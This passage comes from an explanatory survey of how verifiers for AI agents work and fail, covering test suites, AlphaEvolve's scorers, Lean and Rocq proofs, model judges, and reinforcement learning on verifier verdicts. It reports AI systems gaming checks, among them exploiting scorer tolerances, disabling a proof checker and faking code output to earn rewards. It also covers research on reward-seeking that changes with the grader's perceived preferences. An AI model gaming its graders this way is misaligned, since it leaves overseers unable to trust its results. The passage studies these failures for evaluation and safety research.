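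In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write whole verifiers. They discarded 45 of their 267 tasks because the original verifiers were faulty; 35 of those verifiers counted skipped tests as passes. They then gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each remaining task and ran the resulting verifiers on nearly 5,000 hidden candidates. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with a t of 67% and an f of 5.4%. Across all models, t ranged from 21% to 70% and f from 3.7% to 20.8%.

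These average values of f make the verifiers that accept at least one candidate look stricter than they are. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task. Such verifiers are useless, but they lower the average f because they never make a false acceptance.

### Programs that return a score

A scoring program measures how good a candidate is, so an agent can improve the candidate gradually. The best-known systems of this kind began with Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

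One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for as many points as possible with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The score was the number of points in the resulting set. FunSearch reached 512, while the previous record was 496.

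Checking such a set is easy. Its 512 points form 130,816 pairs, and each pair determines the one point that would complete a line. If none of those points is in the set, the set is valid. The check covers every way the claim could be false, so f is zero as long as the checking program is correct.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), extends the method from one short function to whole files of code. It works in a loop:

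1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version.
2. The system picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to specific passages. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies some better ones.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it, beginning with cheap tests so that bad programs drop out early.
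5. The program and its score enter the database, which keeps a varied collection of good programs. The loop then returns to step 2.

FunSearch used millions of samples from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can work with thousands. AlphaEvolve's agent also sees every score. This would soon make a hidden test set unreliable, but it does no harm when the score measures the goal itself, because there are no hidden data to overfit. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Only an exact method counts as a solution, so the scorer rounded the search's approximate numbers to whole or half numbers and tested whether the result was exact.

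When the score comes from a sample, however, a program can score well by luck. AlphaEvolve also improved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a simulator fed with past workloads. To check that the winning rule did not just suit those workloads, Google's engineers tested it on recent ones that the search had not used. They then put it to use, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

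### How wide search exploits a loose scorer

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. They also reported problems on which it fell short, so readers can compare the number of successes with the number of attempts.

AlphaEvolve was very good at finding mistakes in the scoring programs. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so the first scorer counted distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. If two corners are a trillionth of a unit apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most a trillionth, so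 the scorer treated those distances as equal.

A smaller tolerance would only have moved the corners closer together. The remedy was to replace rounded decimals with whole numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions, so that the arithmetic was exact and needed no tolerance. Where exact arithmetic is impractical, interval arithmetic represents each quantity as a range certain to contain the true value, and the scorer uses the least favourable value in that range.

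The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the shape's position only at certain moments can miss that the shape cuts through a wall between them. The scorer used with AlphaEvolve was again conservative and counted only the parts of the shape that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the best known solution.

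Tolerances also cause problems outside mathematics. Rajan ran an attacking agent on 61 scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, and it passed none of them. But deliberately corrupting the reference outputs revealed loose scoring in 5 of 40 tasks. One scorer accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high, and another checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

Even an exact score supports only a limited claim. A set of 512 points proves that 512 is possible but doesn't rule out 513. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced a general formula when the scorer had tested only particular cases, and such a formula is a conjecture however well it scores. For one construction in finite fields, Georgiev and colleagues had another AI system, Deep Think, write a proof, which AlphaProof then translated into Lean.

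### Proofs about code

Proofs can also cover ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check whether it crashes. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for running such tests. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable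 to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), produced 180 million lines.

| | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Code that those entry points never reach |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | That the output is correct |
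| Setting | A single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, several threads, or a real machine that departs from the model |

The properties came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude had little opportunity to choose easy ones. Proving them about the compiled program also means that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for a similar proof about one complete program for the much more common x86 processors.

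The property is weak, since a library that did nothing and exited would satisfy it unless an assertion required more. In some libraries, Claude found and patched bugs before proving that the program could not crash, but the same proof could succeed if a patch removed a feature. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove.

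Other proofs establish more about what a program does. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem rules out lost data, but it would also hold for a compressor that left the data unchanged.

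A fuzzing campaign then ran the code 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified application, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The campaign did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover, at least one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

Whether a proof check can be trusted also depends on the setup around the checker. In one Terminal-Bench 4.1 task, an attacking model got a false Lean proof accepted by writing a tactic that switched off the kernel's check. Lean's Comparator guards against this kind of interference.

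### One try or a million

Suppose an agent produces only wrong programs, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test suite. The table compares this suite with the other verifiers.

| Verifier | Passes after one try | Best result of a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite with f = 0.0001 | 0.01% risk of a wrong acceptance | A wrong acceptance is practically certain |
| Score from a sample, with a standard error of 1 point | Right on average | Almost 5 points too high, if all the programs are equally good |
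| Exact check of a construction | The construction is valid | The construction is valid |
| Proof about the code | The program meets its specification | The program meets its specification |

New data can correct the sampled score, and new tests can correct the verdict on a program that passed an old suite. The last two rows assume a sound checker, and the proof also assumes a specification that matches what its author intended.

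Ordinary tests can help where a specification leaves something out. For example, an agent searching for a provably crash-free version of a library might remove a feature. If the agent has not seen the library's ordinary tests or their results, those tests remain a fair check for this, even after a million tries at the proof.

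## Model judges and agents that check their own work

No program can fully check a financial report, a proof in ordinary prose or software built from a loosely worded request. For tasks like these, operators have a language model judge the result or leave the agent to test its own work. In both cases, the check may miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

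Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers from each of three agents and accepts 98% of the right ones. Some wrong answers are slips, such as a miscopied number, and the judge catches 95% of these. Others come from misreadings of the question that the judge tends to share, and it catches only 5% of these.

| Agent | Right answers | Slips | Misreadings | Judge's accuracy | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only slips | 800 | 200 | 0 | 97% | 5% |
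| Makes both kinds of mistake | 800 | 100 | 100 | 88% | 50% |
| Corrects its slips before submitting | 900 | 0 | 100 | 89% | 95% |

The judge is about equally accurate for the last two agents, but it accepts nearly all of the third agent's errors. The relevant f is therefore the judge's acceptance rate on the errors of the agent in use.

A judge's accuracy can also be high simply because most of the work is right. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, had investment bankers check agents' spreadsheets and presentations against 2,464 written requirements. The agents had met 66.3% of them, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate with an f of 100%. The paper therefore scores judges by F1 on the unmet requirements, which combines the share of unmet requirements a judge finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are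 correct. The paper's own judge, which opens the files and runs code on them, scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash. If it had as many misses as false alarms, its f was about 14%.

### Agents that test their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Model judges read each run to find when the agent first had a complete solution, and noted what the agent's next checks showed. The researchers then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it.

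The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were right.

| Agent | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions detected | Self-passed solutions that were right |
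|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% |

The four agents with the best first solutions detected 49–58% of their own mistakes, and the other six detected 63–72%. Iyengar found the same pattern with fixed programming tests, which catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Unlike a fixed test, an agent checking its own work becomes a more capable checker as it improves, but the stronger agents here still missed a larger share of their mistakes.

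Self-checking is nevertheless useful. Between the first complete solution and the end of the run, the average success rate rose from 32% to 57%. Self-checking works especially well when the agent can use an exact verifier. One agent had to complete a formal proof. Its first version did not compile, but the error message showed where the proof failed, and the agent repaired it.

Training an agent to fix its own mistakes also seems to help. Luo and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-27B to imitate a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 46% to 55% when it was trained on runs produced entirely by the stronger model, and to 63% when it was trained on runs in which the stronger model took over from the small model's first solutions, then checked and repaired them.

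### Errors that carry over

Software usually grows in stages, so later work builds on any undetected error. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages each. They scored every stage with hidden tests and never told the agents the results. The success rate fell from 62.7% at the first stage to 28.5% for the finished feature.

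Agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was the main obstacle. The agents' own tests were little help, as the table shows.

| Previous stage | Stages that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour | The same share when the agent's own tests had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
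| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The paper's totals imply that about 77% of correct stages and about 70% of incorrect ones ended with a passing self-test. In Mayo's terms, a passing self-test gave the claim "this stage is correct" a severity of only about 0.3.

Agents also tended to dismiss failing self-tests. The last self-test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed. Agents confirmed this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the stage's starting code. Some of the dismissals were justified, since 45% of the stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

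Wang and colleagues also examined 60 stages in which the code passed the agent's own tests, which covered every requirement, but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code violated. An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same misreading into both the program and the test.

### Whether an outside judge does better

The record of an agent's run often contains the evidence needed to catch a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent used such evidence and recovered. Another limitation is that a language model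 did the annotation. The figures still support the paper's suggestion of having an independent judge read the record.

General-purpose models are not very good at checking agents' work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in agents' runs, as marked by people. The best scores were 27% on software runs and 32% on computer-use runs. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either raised too many false alarms or missed too many failures.

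Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it then located mistakes better than all six. Training on real agents' mistakes mattered more here than general ability. When the small model chose between several runs of the same agent, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 82% to 90%.

### Judging a proof one error at a time

A proof in ordinary prose is hard to judge because one bad step can invalidate pages of sound argument. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify for settings where valid proofs are rare and experts will read whatever passes. It aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of valid ones. In other words, it sets a minimum for t and then tries to lower f. It works in three steps:

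1. A model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in successively smaller parts of it.
2. For each possible error, a model receives the problem, the full proof and that one objection. It decides 16 times whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The system rejects the proof if any single objection gets enough votes.

The design assumes that checking a particular objection is easier than finding one. It resembles Mayo's advice to replace one large question with several small ones that a test can settle.

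Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on solutions to problems from the Putnam competition. They set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, so f was about 0.22 and t was 0.96. A simple vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof, with a threshold set the same way, rejected none of the invalid proofs.

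This is a good result for a filter but a poor one for a gate. If an agent submits three invalid proofs and the judge's errors on them are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (45/58)³ ≈ 0.53

With ten invalid proofs, it is 92%. Since 58 proofs are a small sample, the true f could plausibly be from 14% to 35%, which would put the figure for three proofs between about 36% and 72%. Even 36% is far above the 5% risk used earlier.

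At the same rates, filtering proofs with OSVerify saves experts a lot of work. If one proof in a hundred is valid, an expert without the filter reads 100 proofs for each valid one found, and an expert with it reads about 24.

The researchers chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, so stronger judges should do better. Training the model that checks objections lowered f on the same problems to about 10%, but they chose the threshold using those same test problems. With leading models, OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, and the main results still held after correction. This shows that the system can find subtle mistakes, but doesn't show what share of them it misses.

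### When more judges help

An unreliable judge can be asked several times, or several judges can be asked. Further votes from the same model measure its opinion more precisely but don't make that opinion more accurate. In the Putnam experiment, increasing the simple vote from 16 judgements to 64 changed the share of invalid proofs it caught from 41% to 40%, with at most 5% of valid proofs rejected.

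Iyengar derives the exact condition under which more votes do harm. Let t₁ and f₁ be the acceptance rates of one judge, and t_k and f_k those of a majority among k judges. On any one task, a majority lowers precision compared with a single judge if

f_k / f₁ > t_k / t₁

Voting hurts if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A majority vote makes the verdict that most judges already favour more likely. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it also means the panel will almost certainly accept a wrong answer that most judges find persuasive.

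In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are right. Of the wrong answers, 60% persuade three quarters of judges and the rest persuade one in twenty. So f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 0.47 with one judge to 0.60 with very many. The effect on precision depends on how the judges treat the right answers.

| How judges treat right answers | t, one judge | t, many judges | Precision, one judge | Precision, many judges |
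|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% persuade every judge, 10% persuade none | 0.9 | 0.9 | 56% | 50% |
| Each persuades 60% of judges | 0.6 | 1.0 | 46% | 53% |

Both patterns occur in practice. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a third of 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of eight model judges. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, with the same average error rate, only about 15% would have passed that many. Increasing the number of votes from one to nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the false acceptance rate f from 0.507 to 0.534 and the true acceptance rate t from 0.931 to 0.955, relative increases of 5.2% and 2.6%. The effect varied between problems, and the overall success rate hardly changed.

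On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. The success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question. An operator who assumed the judges were equally reliable on every question would have expected a gain of 10 points.

Requiring every judge to accept an answer lowers f more than requiring a majority does, but it usually lowers t too. Even then, f can't fall below the share of wrong answers that all the judges accept.

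### Telling a model to test severely

Agents that test their own work badly may only need better instructions. Some developers prompt coding models to act like Popper's ideal scientist, treating each program as a conjecture and trying hard to refute it. İşcan (2026) tested such a prompt in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, an experiment whose hypotheses and thresholds were made public before the data were collected.

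Two control prompts separate the effect of the Popperian procedure from other possible causes of improvement. One kept the Popperian headings but removed the instructions under them. The other, a placebo, gave general programming advice of the same length. Extended tests for the HumanEval exercises, rather than a model judge, determined which programs were correct. In the table, a problem counts as solved if any of the small model's eight attempts was correct.

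| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 163 problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Popperian headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |

İşcan had predicted that the full prompt would improve the stronger model's score by at least 5 percentage points, and it did not. But the model started at 95.1% and could gain at most 4.9 points, so the prediction would have failed even if the prompt had raised its score to 100%. By Mayo's standard, this half of the experiment did not test the prediction.

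The small model had plenty of room to improve, and every longer prompt helped it a great deal. The full procedure solved exactly as many problems as the headings alone, but 24 problems were solved by only one of the two prompts, so the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. This is good evidence that the procedure adds less than 5 points (severity about 0.95), but not that it adds less than 2 (severity about 0.75).

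The small model also could not apply the Popperian standard to its own work. When it tried to choose the best of its eight programs, it was right 25.6% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. It picked the program in one particular position 60% of the time.

A separate model judge's scores were highly consistent from one reading to the next, yet it gave 10 points out of 20 to a text that contained only the Popperian labels. An agent that sees such a judge's verdicts could learn to earn points through wording alone, by supplying the labels.

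The experiment covers two models, one family of prompts, and short exercises, so it does not show that severe testing is useless for code. İşcan concludes only that, in these settings, the benefit came from giving the model a structure to follow.

### Which error rate E-valuator controls

A judge's score is not an error rate. A score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the runs with that score succeed. *E-valuator* turns a judge's scores into a rule with a known error rate. The judge scores an agent's run after every step, and the rule can raise an alarm at any point. To set it up, someone must first label a set of finished runs as successful or failed. The method then has three steps:

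1. Using some of the labelled runs, it learns to estimate how much more probable a series of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one.
2. For each successful run among the rest, it records the highest value that this ratio reached at any step.
3. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, no more than a chosen share of successful runs, such as 5%, would ever cross it.

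The threshold depends on the highest value in the whole run, so checking after every step does not increase the risk. The sequential tests described earlier have the same property.

The guarantee limits false alarms, which are successful runs that the rule flags. With a limit of 5%, t is at least 0.95, but f could have any value. A rule that never flagged a run would satisfy the guarantee with an f of 1. OSVerify's threshold has the same limitation because it is also based only on valid solutions.

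A gate needs the opposite guarantee. *E-valuator* notes that a user can get it by swapping the two hypotheses. The rule would then accept a run only when its scores provide enough evidence of success. It would take its threshold from failed runs, and f would be at most 5%. This requires at least 59 labelled failures, the same number Wang and Qi calculated for their judge.

The swapped guarantee would also cover mistakes that the agent and the judge share, if the labels come from a more reliable source than the judge. These mistakes would be labelled as failures but have high scores, which would raise the threshold. With a weak judge, the threshold might be so high that few correct runs would pass.

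The guarantee applies only to runs like the labelled ones. A new version of the agent, or one that has learned from the judge's verdicts, may fail in different ways, and the operator would then need to label a new set of failures.

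## Training a model on the verifier's verdicts

Many new versions of an agent come from training on the verifier's own verdicts, which changes the agent's mistakes in a particular direction. The usual method for mathematics and code is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one task, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
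3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that task. The result, called the answer's advantage, is positive for accepted answers and negative for rejected ones.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If the verifier accepts or rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

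### How f can rise while the tests stay the same

Suppose that before training, 20% of the sorting agent's programs are right, 72% contain mistakes that the three tests catch, and 8% are the one-pass program, which passes. Training makes passing programs more common. If it eliminates the failing programs and keeps the other two groups in the same proportion to each other, the percentages change as follows.

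| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong programs that fail the tests | 72% | 0% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 8% | 29% |
| False acceptance rate f | 0.10 | 1 |
| Precision | 71% | 71% |

The agent now writes correct programs much more often, but its accepted programs are exactly as reliable as before. The tests accept everything it writes, so they no longer add information. Combining the new base rate of 71% with the old f of 0.10 would give a precision of 96%, but the actual precision is 71%.

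### Youden's index

Training can still work with a verifier that makes many mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many it can make before training fails. If t is the average reward for a right answer and f the average for a wrong one, the difference, J = t − f, is known as Youden's index.

The training program also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share p of the answers is right, the verifier accepts a share s = tp + f(1 − p), and the standard deviation is σ = √(s(1 − s)). Right answers therefore have an average advantage over wrong ones of J/σ. From this, Rad and colleagues derive how fast p changes:

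rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. As long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction:

- If J > 0, p rises towards 1.
- If J = 0, p changes only by chance.
- If J < 0, p falls towards 0.

In this model, a verifier's mistakes slow training but do not change its final result, as long as J is positive. Because of the last factor, a model learns fastest on tasks of medium difficulty and cannot start learning a task it never gets right.

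Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python and randomly replacing correct verdicts with wrong ones. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows J/σ for a task with that success rate, and the model's accuracy after 1,410 training steps.

| t | f | J | J/σ at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.99 | 20.8% |
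| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.54 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.56 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.20 | 0.2% |

The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 show that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. The verifier with f = 0.7 accepts 74% of answers, so σ is 0.44. The one with f = 0 and t = 0.3 accepts only 4%, so σ is 0.19 and the same J gives more than twice the push. Rad and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but by their own formulas, learning at that stage would be faster with the verifier that makes no false rejections.

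The formula does not explain why the verifier in the second row did better than the one in the third, since both start with about the same J/σ. A likely reason is that the formula assumes very large groups of answers. When the model gives eight answers to such a task, the verifier in the third row rejects all of them 73% of the time, and the model then learns nothing.

A gate needs a far more accurate verifier than a positive J guarantees. Training with the verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.7 improved the model slightly, but only 17% of the answers that verifier accepted at the start were right. Reaching the same final accuracy is not guaranteed either. *Checking the Checkers* notes that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

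### Mistakes that pass every time

The formula assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In the experiment, every wrong program had the same chance of passing, and a program that passed once might fail the next time. But a fixed test suite may always accept a particular wrong program. For that program, f is 1, so J is t − 1, which cannot be positive. Training then does not favor a right program over this wrong one, even if J averaged over all mistakes is 0.9.

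Rad and colleagues also prove that when several right answers all earn the reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the rest. The proof uses only the rewards, so it also applies to a wrong answer that always passes. If the one-pass program begins as the agent's most common passing program, the agent could end up writing nothing else after enough training.

Zhang measured the effects of such errors in an experiment whose main hypothesis and threshold were fixed in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, using the few original tests to reward one copy and the much larger extended set to reward the other. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, then used extended tests to score both copies on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

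The copy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points below the other copy. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum tolerable loss Zhang had set. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the loss is below 0.75 points passes with a severity of 0.95. But training had raised each copy's score by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

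The weak tests did reward wrong programs. They gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extended tests, but ability was almost the same. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families, and the upper bound on the gap stayed below the threshold in both. The table covers programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

| Model | Share confirmed as wrong | Correlation with the forecast |
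|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.57% | 0.80 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 45.37% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.78% | 0.70 |

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from each model. The share of passing programs that failed the extended tests predicted well which exercises would later reward such programs. An operator can therefore find many weak spots in a test suite before training.

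False passes did not become more common among the rewarded programs. For the Qwen model, their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is within chance variation. Zhang then ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no increase. The evidence is good for deepseek-coder but weak for Llama, where the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

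Zhang's explanation is that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made and did not introduce new ones. The models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training. For 9 of the 11 persistent faults examined, these outputs were at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed only the weak tests. A constant share of false passes means that precision is constant, but f can still rise, as in the sorting example, because the mistakes that the tests catch become rarer.

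### When training collapses

Egashira, Vero and colleagues found far more serious damage (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and planted particular errors in the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
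| Random mistakes | Slower, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

According to *Checking the Checkers*, final accuracy in one of these models was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of its usual reasoning, but with "python" it wrote what looked like a program and made up the output. The fake code earned the reward every time, while careful arithmetic earned it only when the result was right, so the model stopped doing arithmetic.

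Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. It is roughly the difference between those answers' accuracy and the model's overall accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of the true rewards. If the model is right 20% of the time overall, the standard deviation is 0.4. The conditional advantage is then +0.5 for a trigger whose answers are right 40% of the time and −0.4 for one whose answers are right 4% of the time.

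They repeated the training with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually stopped progress early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did no harm, because the model used them less and less before the false reward could reinforce them.

An error rate measured before training reveals little of this. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, f rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. All answers then earned the same reward, and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. This lowered f at the start but made the final result worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

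### Why one experiment was harmless and the other was not

Neither result is a measurement artifact, and both involve errors that repeat. *Checking the Checkers* attributes the difference to whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In the arithmetic experiment, one word worked on every task, so each success reinforced a general habit. The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from exercise to exercise, so a program that slips through one doesn't work on the next, and there is no general habit to reinforce. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false passes, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

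This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The experiments also differ in their tasks, their models and how much the models learned (about 70 points in arithmetic but only 2 in programming). A stronger model might learn a habit that works across many weak test suites, such as detecting when a test is running. Training length is a less likely explanation, since the arithmetic models collapsed within 500 steps.

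Verifiers in real use can have flaws that a model can exploit on every task. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model judge that tended to accept answers with a typical reasoning opener. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another case, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Model judges therefore seem more dangerous as a source of rewards than short test suites with a similar f.

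### Models that aim at the grader

The most general habit would be to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that finds a way to fake a test but refrains because the grader might detect it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

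Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want. A model that shares the developers' aims and one that seeks only the grader's approval would both pass, so in Mayo's terms these tests have almost no severity for the claim that a passing model shares those aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a test in which the two models would behave differently.

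Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what its grader rewards. According to one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models were saved versions from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

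| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The gap also trended upward on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned harmless matters of style. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

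Training on verdicts does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it is some evidence that reward-seeking is not inevitable.

Variety in the training tasks may partly explain the difference between o3 and Olmo. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model being trained seldom reasons that way at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test this explanation.

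A reward-seeking agent resembles the attackers that Rajan used against programming tests. Its mistakes are likely to be ones it predicts will pass, so an f measured on unintentional mistakes would be too low. If the agent can also detect when someone is measuring f, it may behave better during the measurement than afterwards.

### Better models make less visible mistakes

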